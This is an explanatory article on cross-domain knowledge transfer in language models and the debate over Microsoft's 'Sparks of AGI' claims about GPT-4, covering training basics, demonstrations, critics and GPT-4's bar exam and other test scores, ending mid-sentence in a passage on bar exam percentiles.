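# Cross-domain knowledge transfer in large language models and the debate over whether GPT-4 shows general intelligence

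## What is cross-domain transfer, and how did one model come to cover many subjects?

Cross-domain transfer is a change in how well a machine-learning system performs in one subject as a result of training in another. Transfer is positive if performance improves, as when extra training on computer code makes a system better at answering legal questions, and negative if performance gets worse. The term comes up most often with large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. One such model can answer questions about contracts, write a program and discuss a novel, but it takes separate evidence to show that what the model learned in one field helps it in the others. The question of transfer reached a wide public in March 2023, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

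### How a model learns from text

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Later, it assigns higher probabilities to "right", "around" or "back".

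The mathematics is short. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to a token, given all the tokens before it. During training, a program runs the model over real text, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If "right" had a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69, and if it had 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves all the weights a little, and goes on to the next batch of text.

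This procedure does not distinguish between subjects. An equally wrong guess in a chemistry textbook, a court judgment or a recipe receives the same penalty, and the correction goes to the same weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 drew about 60% of its training examples from a filtered copy of the public web, 22% from a more selective collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Each update to the model's 175 billion weights averaged over a batch of up to 3.2 million tokens, enough to hold a tax guide, a football report and a biology lecture many times over. OpenAI did not reserve any weights for particular subjects, though training may lead some to specialise.

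Engineers call this first and largest stage pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text and is awkward to use for anything else. OpenAI (2023) explained that if a person typed a request for a story about a princess into the GPT-4 base model, the model would usually extend the sentence, perhaps with "who loves horses", instead of writing the story.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or tasks, turns the base model into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, people write sample answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and it seems to have added little to GPT-4's knowledge of subjects such as law and biology, which came mostly from predicting text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical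 Report* (2023) compared the base model with the fine-tuned one on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average.

### From one model per task to one model for many

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained a separate model for each task. They trained a translation system on translations, for example, and a system for answering questions about a document on different data. Radford and colleagues called such systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Most work on language models also used a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. By 2018 researchers had begun to pretrain one model and fine-tune copies of it, which saved effort, but each new task still required its own labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

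GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2019, was based on the observation that a task can be described in words and so can be part of the text given to a model. A translation system estimates p(output | input), but a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might need translating, summarising or correcting. The web is also full of small demonstrations of tasks. GPT-2's training set contained sentences that quote a French phrase and then give the English for it, and a model cannot predict such sentences well without doing a little translation.

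The team therefore collected the most varied text it could find, which came to 8 million documents (40 gigabytes) from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could predict text from Wikipedia, news and books better than models trained specifically on those sources. It still did poorly on other tasks, correctly answering only about 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions set.

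GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, and Brown and colleagues used it to test how far the prompt, the text a user gives the model, could replace fine-tuning. Without changing the model's weights, they gave it an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), or an instruction with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, while a fine-tuned model called T5-11B scored 50.1%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.6% with no examples to 29.9% with many but remained below that of the fine-tuned systems.

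OpenAI's researchers named this "in-context learning", but it is not entirely clear what the model learns. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Several examples probably helped by showing that the answer had to be exactly one word, not by teaching the model more English, and a single example was probably too few to make the pattern recognisable. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

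By then researchers needed a test as broad as the models' training text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models) called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Models answer these by next-token prediction too. The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

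Random guessing scores 25%. Workers without special training, whom the team recruited online, scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. The largest scored 43.9% overall, ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

### Breadth, transfer and skill combination

A high average on MMLU is evidence of breadth, meaning that the model does well in many subjects, whatever the reason. A model that answers one question about the Monroe Doctrine and another about the boiling point of ethanol shows breadth on a small scale, even if it learned the two facts from unrelated pages.

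Transfer is a causal claim, so it takes a comparison to establish it. Suppose engineers train two copies of a model on the same general text D and give one of them computer code as well. If S(law) stands for the score on a law test, then

transfer from code to law = S(law) after training on D plus code − S(law) after training on D alone

If the copy without code scores 60% and the copy with code scores 63%, the transfer is three points. In practice the design needs more care. Code lengthens the training run, so the other copy should get an equal amount of some other text, or the three points might come from more training of any sort. (Older papers also speak of "zero-shot transfer" when a pretrained model does a task without fine-tuning. That is a different usage, since it doesn't compare subjects.)

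Skill combination means using skills from several fields together in one task. For example, a client might ask what a supplier owes for paying eight months late under a contract that provides for compound interest. To answer, a model must know a rule of contract law, do some arithmetic, and apply the arithmetic to the right sum from the right date. It could do well on separate tests of law and arithmetic and still get this wrong. A correct answer wouldn't demonstrate transfer, because the model may have learned law and arithmetic separately and combined them only when answering.

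Breadth alone proves little about transfer, because a system can cover many subjects without any of them helping another. For example, a system could contain one network trained only on law and another trained only on chemistry, with a switch that sends each question to the appropriate network. It would cover both subjects with no transfer between them, since no chemistry text was used to train the network that answers legal questions. With 57 such networks, one for each subject in MMLU, the system could do well on the whole benchmark, and its scores would look just like those of a single model in which every subject had helped every other. Hendrycks and colleagues expected something of the kind, and wrote that future entrants might be single models or mixtures of experts.

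GPT-3 used the same weights for every subject, which made transfer possible. Each training update on a chemistry text changed weights that the model also used for legal texts. That change could help with legal texts, hurt or make no noticeable difference, and we can't tell which from the shared weights alone. Even within a subject, knowledge doesn't spread automatically. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, it spelled out the rule correctly but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. By 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, but we still can't assume that a model will apply a principle it has learned wherever it is relevant.

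Two results from these early papers suggest transfer but don't quite establish it. Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training text, yet GPT-2 still beat the previous record on one standard collection of Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 17.48 against 18.3. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Learning therefore carried over from one source to another. But the rest of the web discusses the same people, places and events as Wikipedia, so the test articles may have covered the same subjects as the training text in different prose.

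The other case is UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion weights that was fine-tuned on existing sets of questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on MMLU without further tuning, and it scored 48.9%, five points more than a version of GPT-3 about sixteen times its size. Fine-tuning on other questions seems to have helped, but the two models also differed in architecture and pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Some of the fine-tuning questions may also have covered the same material as the test. Two other models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 27.9% and 27.1%, barely better than guessing, even after training on the same questions and some of MMLU's own.

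### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The launch statement, quoted that day on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), described a model that accepted images as well as text and was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", but reached human level on various professional and academic tests. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, about twice GPT-3's result. Within weeks, 14 Microsoft researchers argued in the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4's range made it an early form of AGI, a machine with broad, human-level ability. Critics doubted that test scores could support this claim, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data and partly because there was no agreed definition of AGI.

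OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4. The model was a Transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from other companies, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human ratings. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the make-up of the training data and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

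This was a serious loss for the study of transfer. Outsiders knew the proportions of GPT-3's training mix and how many weights it had, but they couldn't tell how much of GPT-4's training text was law or code, or how far different subjects shared the same weights. They also couldn't train a second copy without the code. That is why much of the evidence on transfer comes from other, smaller models.

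OpenAI disclosed more about how it forecast GPT-4's performance. Its engineers fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to results from smaller models, where L is a model's final prediction error and C is the computing power used to train it. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error. This was an engineering achievement, but it has little bearing on transfer, because the total error would also fall smoothly if each subject improved on its own.

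GPT-4 is no longer generally available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April* reported in 2025 that OpenAI would remove it from the ChatGPT app on 30 April of that year but keep it available to developers through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the API shutdown date for the original March 2023 version and 23 October 2026 for the remaining standard version. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Changelog* dates to 3 September 2026. A model that has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, although OpenAI says customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Most researchers who doubt a result from 2023 therefore can't put the same questions to the same model and have to rely on what its first testers wrote down.

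## What did Microsoft's researchers claim about GPT-4, and on what evidence?

Microsoft's researchers had access to GPT-4 about six months before the public did. *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio show This American Life, reported that a group at the company's headquarters saw a demonstration in September 2022. A limited number of staff could then use the model if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Several of them were sceptics. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was uneasy about how much the company was investing in the technology. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, thought language models were doing his wife's party trick. She is a psychologist who once convinced a mathematics professor that she was a mathematician by repeating a phrase she had picked up from Eldan.

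After weeks of long mathematical conversations with GPT-4, Eldan gave up the comparison. In March 2023 he, Lee and 12 colleagues published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (the Sparks paper), which ran to more than 150 pages. The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, headed Microsoft's research group on the foundations of machine learning.

### The claim

The team made its key claim cautiously, writing that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". The Decoder reported that the researchers used a definition of AGI as a human-level system and called GPT-4 only a first step towards more general systems. They put ChatGPT and Google's PaLM in the same new generation of models, with GPT-4 well ahead of both.

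Microsoft's researchers based their claim on the range and novelty of the tasks GPT-4 could solve. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes them as saying that it could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields without special prompting. They added that its performance on these tasks was strikingly close to a human's.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, picked out the paper's bolder statement that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". On Twitter, Bubeck announced that "the sparks of #AGI have been ignited". The linguist Emily Bender read that line out with some dismay in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Anyone who saw only the title and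 the tweet would have seen a stronger claim than the one in the abstract.

Bubeck explained what he meant by "incomplete" in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month. He said GPT-4 was "lowercase" AGI because it could discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and deal with people. It was not yet AGI in capitals because it had no memory between sessions and users couldn't easily teach it anything new. He thought it would qualify with those two abilities. He did not think a general intelligence had to cope with every environment or always make the best choice, since people do neither.

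The researchers' claim is mostly about the breadth of GPT-4's abilities, though some of their examples show it combining skills. It is not a claim about transfer, because they had no version of GPT-4 trained without, for example, medical text to compare it with.

### Why the team made up its own tasks

Bubeck's group didn't rely on benchmarks, the usual starting point for machine-learning researchers, mainly because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and couldn't rule out that the tests were in it. The data probably did include at least one set of tests, BIG-bench, a collection of around 200 organised by Google. Its creators had planted a code in the files to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

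Bubeck also thought that the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and that exams for people measured the wrong thing. The team gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. He considered it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire the model, because interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 wouldn't. Open-ended writing was hard to score for a different reason. A benchmark might compare the model's film review with a person's, but a review that differs from the person's could be worse or better.

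The team therefore worked more like psychologists testing an unfamiliar subject. They invented tasks that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen before, read its answers, and followed up with variations. They used an early, text-only version that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output.

This approach makes it harder for a model to succeed by reciting a stored answer. It also loses most of what makes benchmarks useful, because the same people choose the questions and judge the answers, and a few striking successes don't establish a success rate. The team acknowledged in their introduction that the approach was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the team over this admission in a May 2023 New York Times story, which Khaleej Times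 reprinted.

### The unicorn

In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code inside mathematical documents. A TikZ program is a list of instructions such as "draw an ellipse of this size, centred on this point". The idea came from his young daughter's love of unicorns and his own use of TikZ at work. The code GPT-4 wrote produced a crude but recognisable animal with an oval body, four rectangles for legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head, and a small yellow triangle for the horn.

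Bubeck's colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn drawing from the web. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had posted one in TikZ, but the team ran another test. They deleted the lines that drew the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and pasted the altered code into a fresh session. When they told GPT-4 that the code drew a unicorn that needed a horn, it put the horn on the head.

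In Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 feature in Nature, Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". "Undeniable" is too strong, but this is the best of the demonstrations because the follow-up tested whether GPT-4 was only reproducing a stored unicorn drawing. It would have had no stored answer for a flipped, hornless version. GPT-4 had to work out which of several shapes was the head and calculate a position at the right end of it. That takes some grasp of how numbers in code correspond to places in a picture, in a model that had been trained on text. The task required little knowledge of unicorns beyond the fact that the horn goes on the head, and one drawing doesn't show how often GPT-4 would succeed with other objects.

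### The eggs, the laptop and the marshmallow

Another task was meant to require a sense of how physical objects behave. The team told GPT-4 that they had a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asked how to stack them stably. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, spaced apart. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

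Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer" and said it wasn't online. The plan is sensible because it uses all nine eggs to spread the laptop's weight and puts the fragile and pointed objects where they can do little harm, though loose eggs on a book might still roll. The contrast with ChatGPT is informative because both models were trained to predict text, but only GPT-4 came up with something a person might try.

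Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, then tested GPT-4 with different objects. *Large language models aren't people*, an MIT Technology Review article (Heaven, 2023), reports that she asked it how to stack a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and some pudding in a bowl. A reasonable answer would put the bowl or the glass at the bottom and the toothpick near the top, perhaps stuck into the marshmallow. GPT-4's answer was to stand the toothpick in the pudding, put the marshmallow on the toothpick, and balance the full glass of water on the marshmallow. The answer included a warning that the stack was delicate and might not be very stable.

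If GPT-4 had a dependable understanding of weight and support, it should have rejected that arrangement. But Mitchell's puzzle may be harder, because it has no large, flat, rigid object like the book or the laptop. She was also probably using the public version of GPT-4, which Microsoft described as less powerful than the one its researchers had tested. And with only one puzzle on each side, a model that solved half of such puzzles could easily have produced both results. To find out how good GPT-4 was at stacking, someone would have needed to write a few dozen lists of objects, give each to the same version of GPT-4 several times, and have people who didn't know the purpose of the test grade the answers.

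### The rhyming proof and other mixtures

One of the team's first requests was for a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof goes back to Euclid. Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and form the number

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N has a prime factor that isn't on the list. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, N is 31, which is a new prime. Since this works for any finite list, no finite list contains every prime.

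GPT-4's poem impressed Bubeck both as mathematics and as verse. "At that point, I was like: What is going on?" he said in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The task tests whether a model can keep an argument valid while choosing words for their sound. The proof itself is poor evidence of mathematical ability, because it appears in many textbooks and web pages and was surely in GPT-4's training data many times. Several other tasks also required combining skills. The team asked for a letter to Mahatma Gandhi's wife, in Gandhi's voice, supporting an electron as a candidate for US president. They also asked for a program that would take a person's age, sex, weight, height and blood test results and judge the risk of diabetes. GPT-4 did what they asked each time. Probably nobody had written the Gandhi letter before, but it is hard to say what would count as getting it wrong.

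A puzzle about beliefs affected Lee most. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and while he is away Mark moves the cat to a box. The question is where everyone thinks the cat is when both men come back. GPT-4 answered that John would think it was in the basket and Mark that it was in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing, since they were not sentient. This is weaker evidence than the unicorn, because psychologists have used stories like it for decades to test young children and GPT-4 had probably encountered similar puzzles. Lee told This American Life that he still wasn't willing to say the model truly understood.

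### How Bubeck thought it had happened

Bubeck had a theory about how predicting the next word could produce GPT-4's abilities. Neural networks trained on large datasets tend to learn the structure behind the data. Networks that learn to label photographs, for instance, develop edge detectors in their early layers, though they aren't explicitly trained to detect edges. Bubeck suggested that GPT-4's training text was so varied that the only structure common to all of it was intelligence. He called this a reasonable hypothesis and expected researchers to spend years working out whether it was correct.

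Bubeck supported this claim with an experiment on transfer. He described two networks that learn to solve systems of linear equations. Network A trains on the equations alone, and network B trains on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. Bubeck said network B did "much, much, much better". After training on systems with three variables, it could solve systems with four or five, but network A could not. He doubted that network B had learned the method from Wikipedia's article on linear equations. He thought the varied text had forced it to find more general principles that it could apply to the equations.

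If that is right, it is positive transfer from general prose to algebra. But he was summarising informally and gave no scores. Network B also had far more training text in total, which may explain some of its advantage. The experiment was small and used only one kind of problem. Its result makes Bubeck's account of GPT-4 more plausible but does not test it.

### What GPT-4 could not do

The team were open about GPT-4's failures and gave a whole section of the paper to planning. Bubeck's favourite example starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks GPT-4 to change one digit to reach a new total, such as 591. The answer is to change the first 7 to an 8, which adds 3. Changing the 7 in 27 to an 8 would add 21. A person would try a few digits before answering, but GPT-4 chose one more or less at random, worked through the sum and got the wrong total.

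Bubeck blamed the way GPT-4 produces text. It writes one word at a time, so it can only try out and discard digits in the answer itself. A wrong guess then becomes part of the input for everything that follows (Bubeck said that the failure "becomes part of its truth"), and GPT-4 tended to go on justifying it.

Some arithmetic tests in the paper support this explanation. GPT-4 often got expressions such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when it had to answer immediately. When the team told it to write out the intermediate steps first, its accuracy reached 100% with numbers from 1 to 40 and 90% with numbers from 1 to 200. So the model could do the steps but needed to write them out.

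A poetry task is harder to interpret. The team asked for a short poem whose last sentence used the words of its first sentence in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards. It may have failed to plan ahead and choose an opening that worked both ways, or it may have had trouble with the idea of reversal. In another test, the team gave it made-up programming functions that worked backwards, and it called them as if they were the ordinary versions. That result also seems to conflict with Bubeck's remark in the interview that GPT-4 could use any tool a user invented and described to it.

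GPT-4 also failed in more ordinary ways. It couldn't solve a Sudoku and was terrible at noughts and crosses. When it gave the researchers the location of a McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it put the restaurant near gate C2, without hedging, when it was at B3. A second copy of GPT-4 was good at catching made-up details when it could compare a summary with the original text, but Bubeck knew of no reliable fix for false statements about the wider world.

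He thought next-word prediction might be good enough for training a model but too limiting when the model writes, and the paper raised the possibility that AGI would need a different approach. Since 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have worked around part of the problem within the same framework by training models to write out long stretches of working, including false starts, before answering.

Bubeck thought GPT-4's clearest limit was that it couldn't discover anything new, such as a proof of a theorem that no human had proved. If a system ever did that, he said, there would be no more ambiguity. He imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. By 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that no human had proved, though this doesn't count in favour of GPT-4.

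### The definition of intelligence

To argue that GPT-4 showed general intelligence, the team used a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The team chose tasks to cover this list. For example, they used mathematics and coding to test reasoning and abstract thought, and games and tool use to test planning, problem-solving and, to some extent, learning.

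Bender looked up the source and was appalled. The statement is an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", which the Wall Street Journal printed on 13 December 1994. Gottfredson wrote it in response to the uproar over claims about race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*, a book published that year. Bender had hoped that the psychologists were distancing themselves from the book, but they defended intelligence tests as unbiased against Black Americans and wrote that average IQ scores differ between racial and ethnic groups. Bender and Hanna called this racist. Hanna also complained more broadly that computer scientists borrow whatever looks measurable from a neighbouring field without asking where it came from.

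The objection is a serious criticism of the choice of source, but it weakens the argument about GPT-4 less. Nothing in the list of abilities depends on the editorial's claims about race, and the team could have found much the same list elsewhere. Bender's other objection is more fundamental and concerns what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. We can learn something about a person from a bar exam because we know roughly how exam results relate to a person's other abilities, but nobody had established any such relation for language models. Choosing tasks to match a list of abilities doesn't show that the tasks measure those abilities.

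Another difficulty with using this definition is that it includes planning and learning from experience, and the team reported that GPT-4 was bad at planning and mostly incapable of learning from experience. Because the definition doesn't specify how many of the abilities a system must have, or how much of each, readers can disagree over whether the same results make GPT-4 an incomplete general intelligence or not one at all.

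When he discussed the work on Microsoft's podcast, Bubeck said that intelligence was very hard to define and that people recognise it when they see it; he didn't rely on the 1994 definition. He hoped that comparing natural intelligence with a second, very different example would help researchers define it better. As Bender noticed, the paper also acknowledged that the field might need a more robust definition.

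### The first critics

Marcus published his reply the day after the paper came out. He called it a press release "masquerading as science", and asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot ELIZA might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The comparison isn't quite fair, since none of those could both write a program and discuss a contract. But he was right that "early" and "incomplete" set no minimum standard, which makes the paper's claim hard to refute.

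Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper presented interesting phenomena but then made "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that people who hear that a system is highly intelligent will trust it even when it is deeply flawed. Sap accused large companies of using the research paper format for public relations. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Bubeck and Lee said they chose the phrase "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

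Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that GPT-4 was powerful but thought it unclear whether anything like human reasoning produced its text. She said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, including the people who work on them, and that people shouldn't think of AI and humans as rivals in a game show. Bubeck had already conceded some of this in his interview. He called anthropomorphism "a big danger", though he admitted he was somewhat disappointed that the model didn't remember the good times they'd had together. He also said that GPT-4's intelligence was clearly not human-like, because it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then slip up when adding two numbers.

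Some researchers also argued that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world, which GPT-4 lacked. Bubeck saw no reason an intelligent being couldn't live entirely in the digital world. They disagreed about what "general intelligence" means, so further tests of GPT-4 would not have resolved the dispute.

### Could anyone check?

The most damaging criticism was that outside researchers couldn't repeat the work. Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were "not reproducible" because it wasn't clear exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Microsoft's own statement that the public version was weaker supports her criticism. The public model also kept changing, and some researchers reported that newer versions performed quite differently from those in the published literature.

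Outsiders could put the same questions to the public version of GPT-4, which was weaker than the earlier version Microsoft had tested. If the public version also drew a unicorn and restored its horn, that would be good evidence that the earlier one could. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because Microsoft could reply that the earlier version would have succeeded. Mitchell's marshmallow example is therefore a fair criticism of the GPT-4 that people could use, but it can't refute the Sparks paper's claim about a model she had no access to.

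The secrecy about training data was also a problem for Microsoft's team, who could run the early model as often as they liked but, by Bubeck's own account, didn't know what it had been trained on. He based his claim that the stacking puzzle and the TikZ unicorn were not online on his own searches and his sense of what people post. Altered tasks such as the missing horn reduce this problem and were the team's best defence. Marcus thought this defence was weakening too, because the computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was starting to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, a puzzle might not stay new for long after someone had tried it.

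## How well did GPT-4 do in law, mathematics, programming and literature?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published many test scores, which outsiders could check more easily than Microsoft's demonstrations. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams written for people and benchmarks written for language models. The best-known result was a score on the American bar exam that, according to OpenAI, placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of candidates.

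OpenAI got the exams from recent official papers or practice books, and said it had not trained GPT-4 for any of them. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 saw a few solved examples, wrote an explanation and chose a letter. It answered each written question once, and OpenAI hired one or two experienced markers to grade the essays. If OpenAI found some of an exam's questions in the training data, it also scored the exam without them and reported the lower score.

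The table gives the main results in the four fields. Percentiles show the share of human candidates who scored lower.

| Field | Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
| Law | LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 92.0% | 57.1% |
| Mathematics | SAT Math | 700 of 800 (about 89th) | 590 (about 70th) |
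| Mathematics | AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| Mathematics | AMC 10 (school competition) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Programming | HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| Programming | LeetCode, easy | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| Programming | LeetCode, hard | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Programming | Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Literature | GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
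| Literature | GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| Literature | AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

### Law: how GPT-4 got 298

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. The exam takes twelve hours over two days. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for 200 points, write six essays for 120, and complete two "performance tests" for 80. In each performance test, they use a supplied file of facts and legal materials to produce a piece of lawyer's work, such as a memo. The pass mark is between 260 and 273 out of 400, depending on the state.

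OpenAI left the bar exam to outside collaborators, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito and two colleagues at the legal software company Casetext. For the multiple-choice part, reported in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), they used a full-length practice paper from the organisation that writes the real exam. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% correct over several runs, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and 68.0% for the average student. It was best at contracts (88%) and worst at civil procedure (61%), and in torts it scored 65%, below the students' 71%. Its result on this part converted to 157 points on the exam's own scale.

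The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The team split each one into its sub-questions and gave GPT-4 these one at a time, because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, then discussed the answers and agreed on marks out of six, using as a guide some good answers by real candidates that state bars had published. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests. The points the team awarded match a simple proportion:

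(4.2 ÷ 6) × 120 = 84 and (4.2 ÷ 6) × 80 = 56

Adding 157 gives 297, one point less than OpenAI reported. On the real exam, examiners instead rescale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice part. The scaled score for a 4.2 therefore depends on how well the other candidates wrote.

In its weakest answers, GPT-4 miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which is notoriously hard for law students too. It did better on the performance tests than the team had feared. These tests are set in invented states, and candidates must use only the law in the file provided, even where it differs from real law. In one, GPT-4 correctly worked out that the law of "Columbia", not "Franklin", would decide whether a marriage could be annulled, while ChatGPT got this wrong.

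### Law: the 90th percentile

The examiners don't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, so the team took GPT-4's percentile from a chart for a similar exam in Illinois. They mentioned it only in a footnote to their 2023 draft, but OpenAI displayed it prominently. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked into where the number came from.

Martínez (2024) pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4 matches the Illinois chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at that percentile. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the most recent July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

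Even in July, around 23% of candidates are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates. The average first-time score on the multiple-choice part is 143.8, which he doubled to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

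Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, calculated from the share of candidates who failed. His percentiles imply a σ of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than 62% of a normal distribution.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time candidates fall below 270 in his model and 62% fall below 298, so GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is

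(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives this as the 48th percentile, but his results say the 45th. (The 48th is his figure for a score of 300.) He did the same for each half of the exam:

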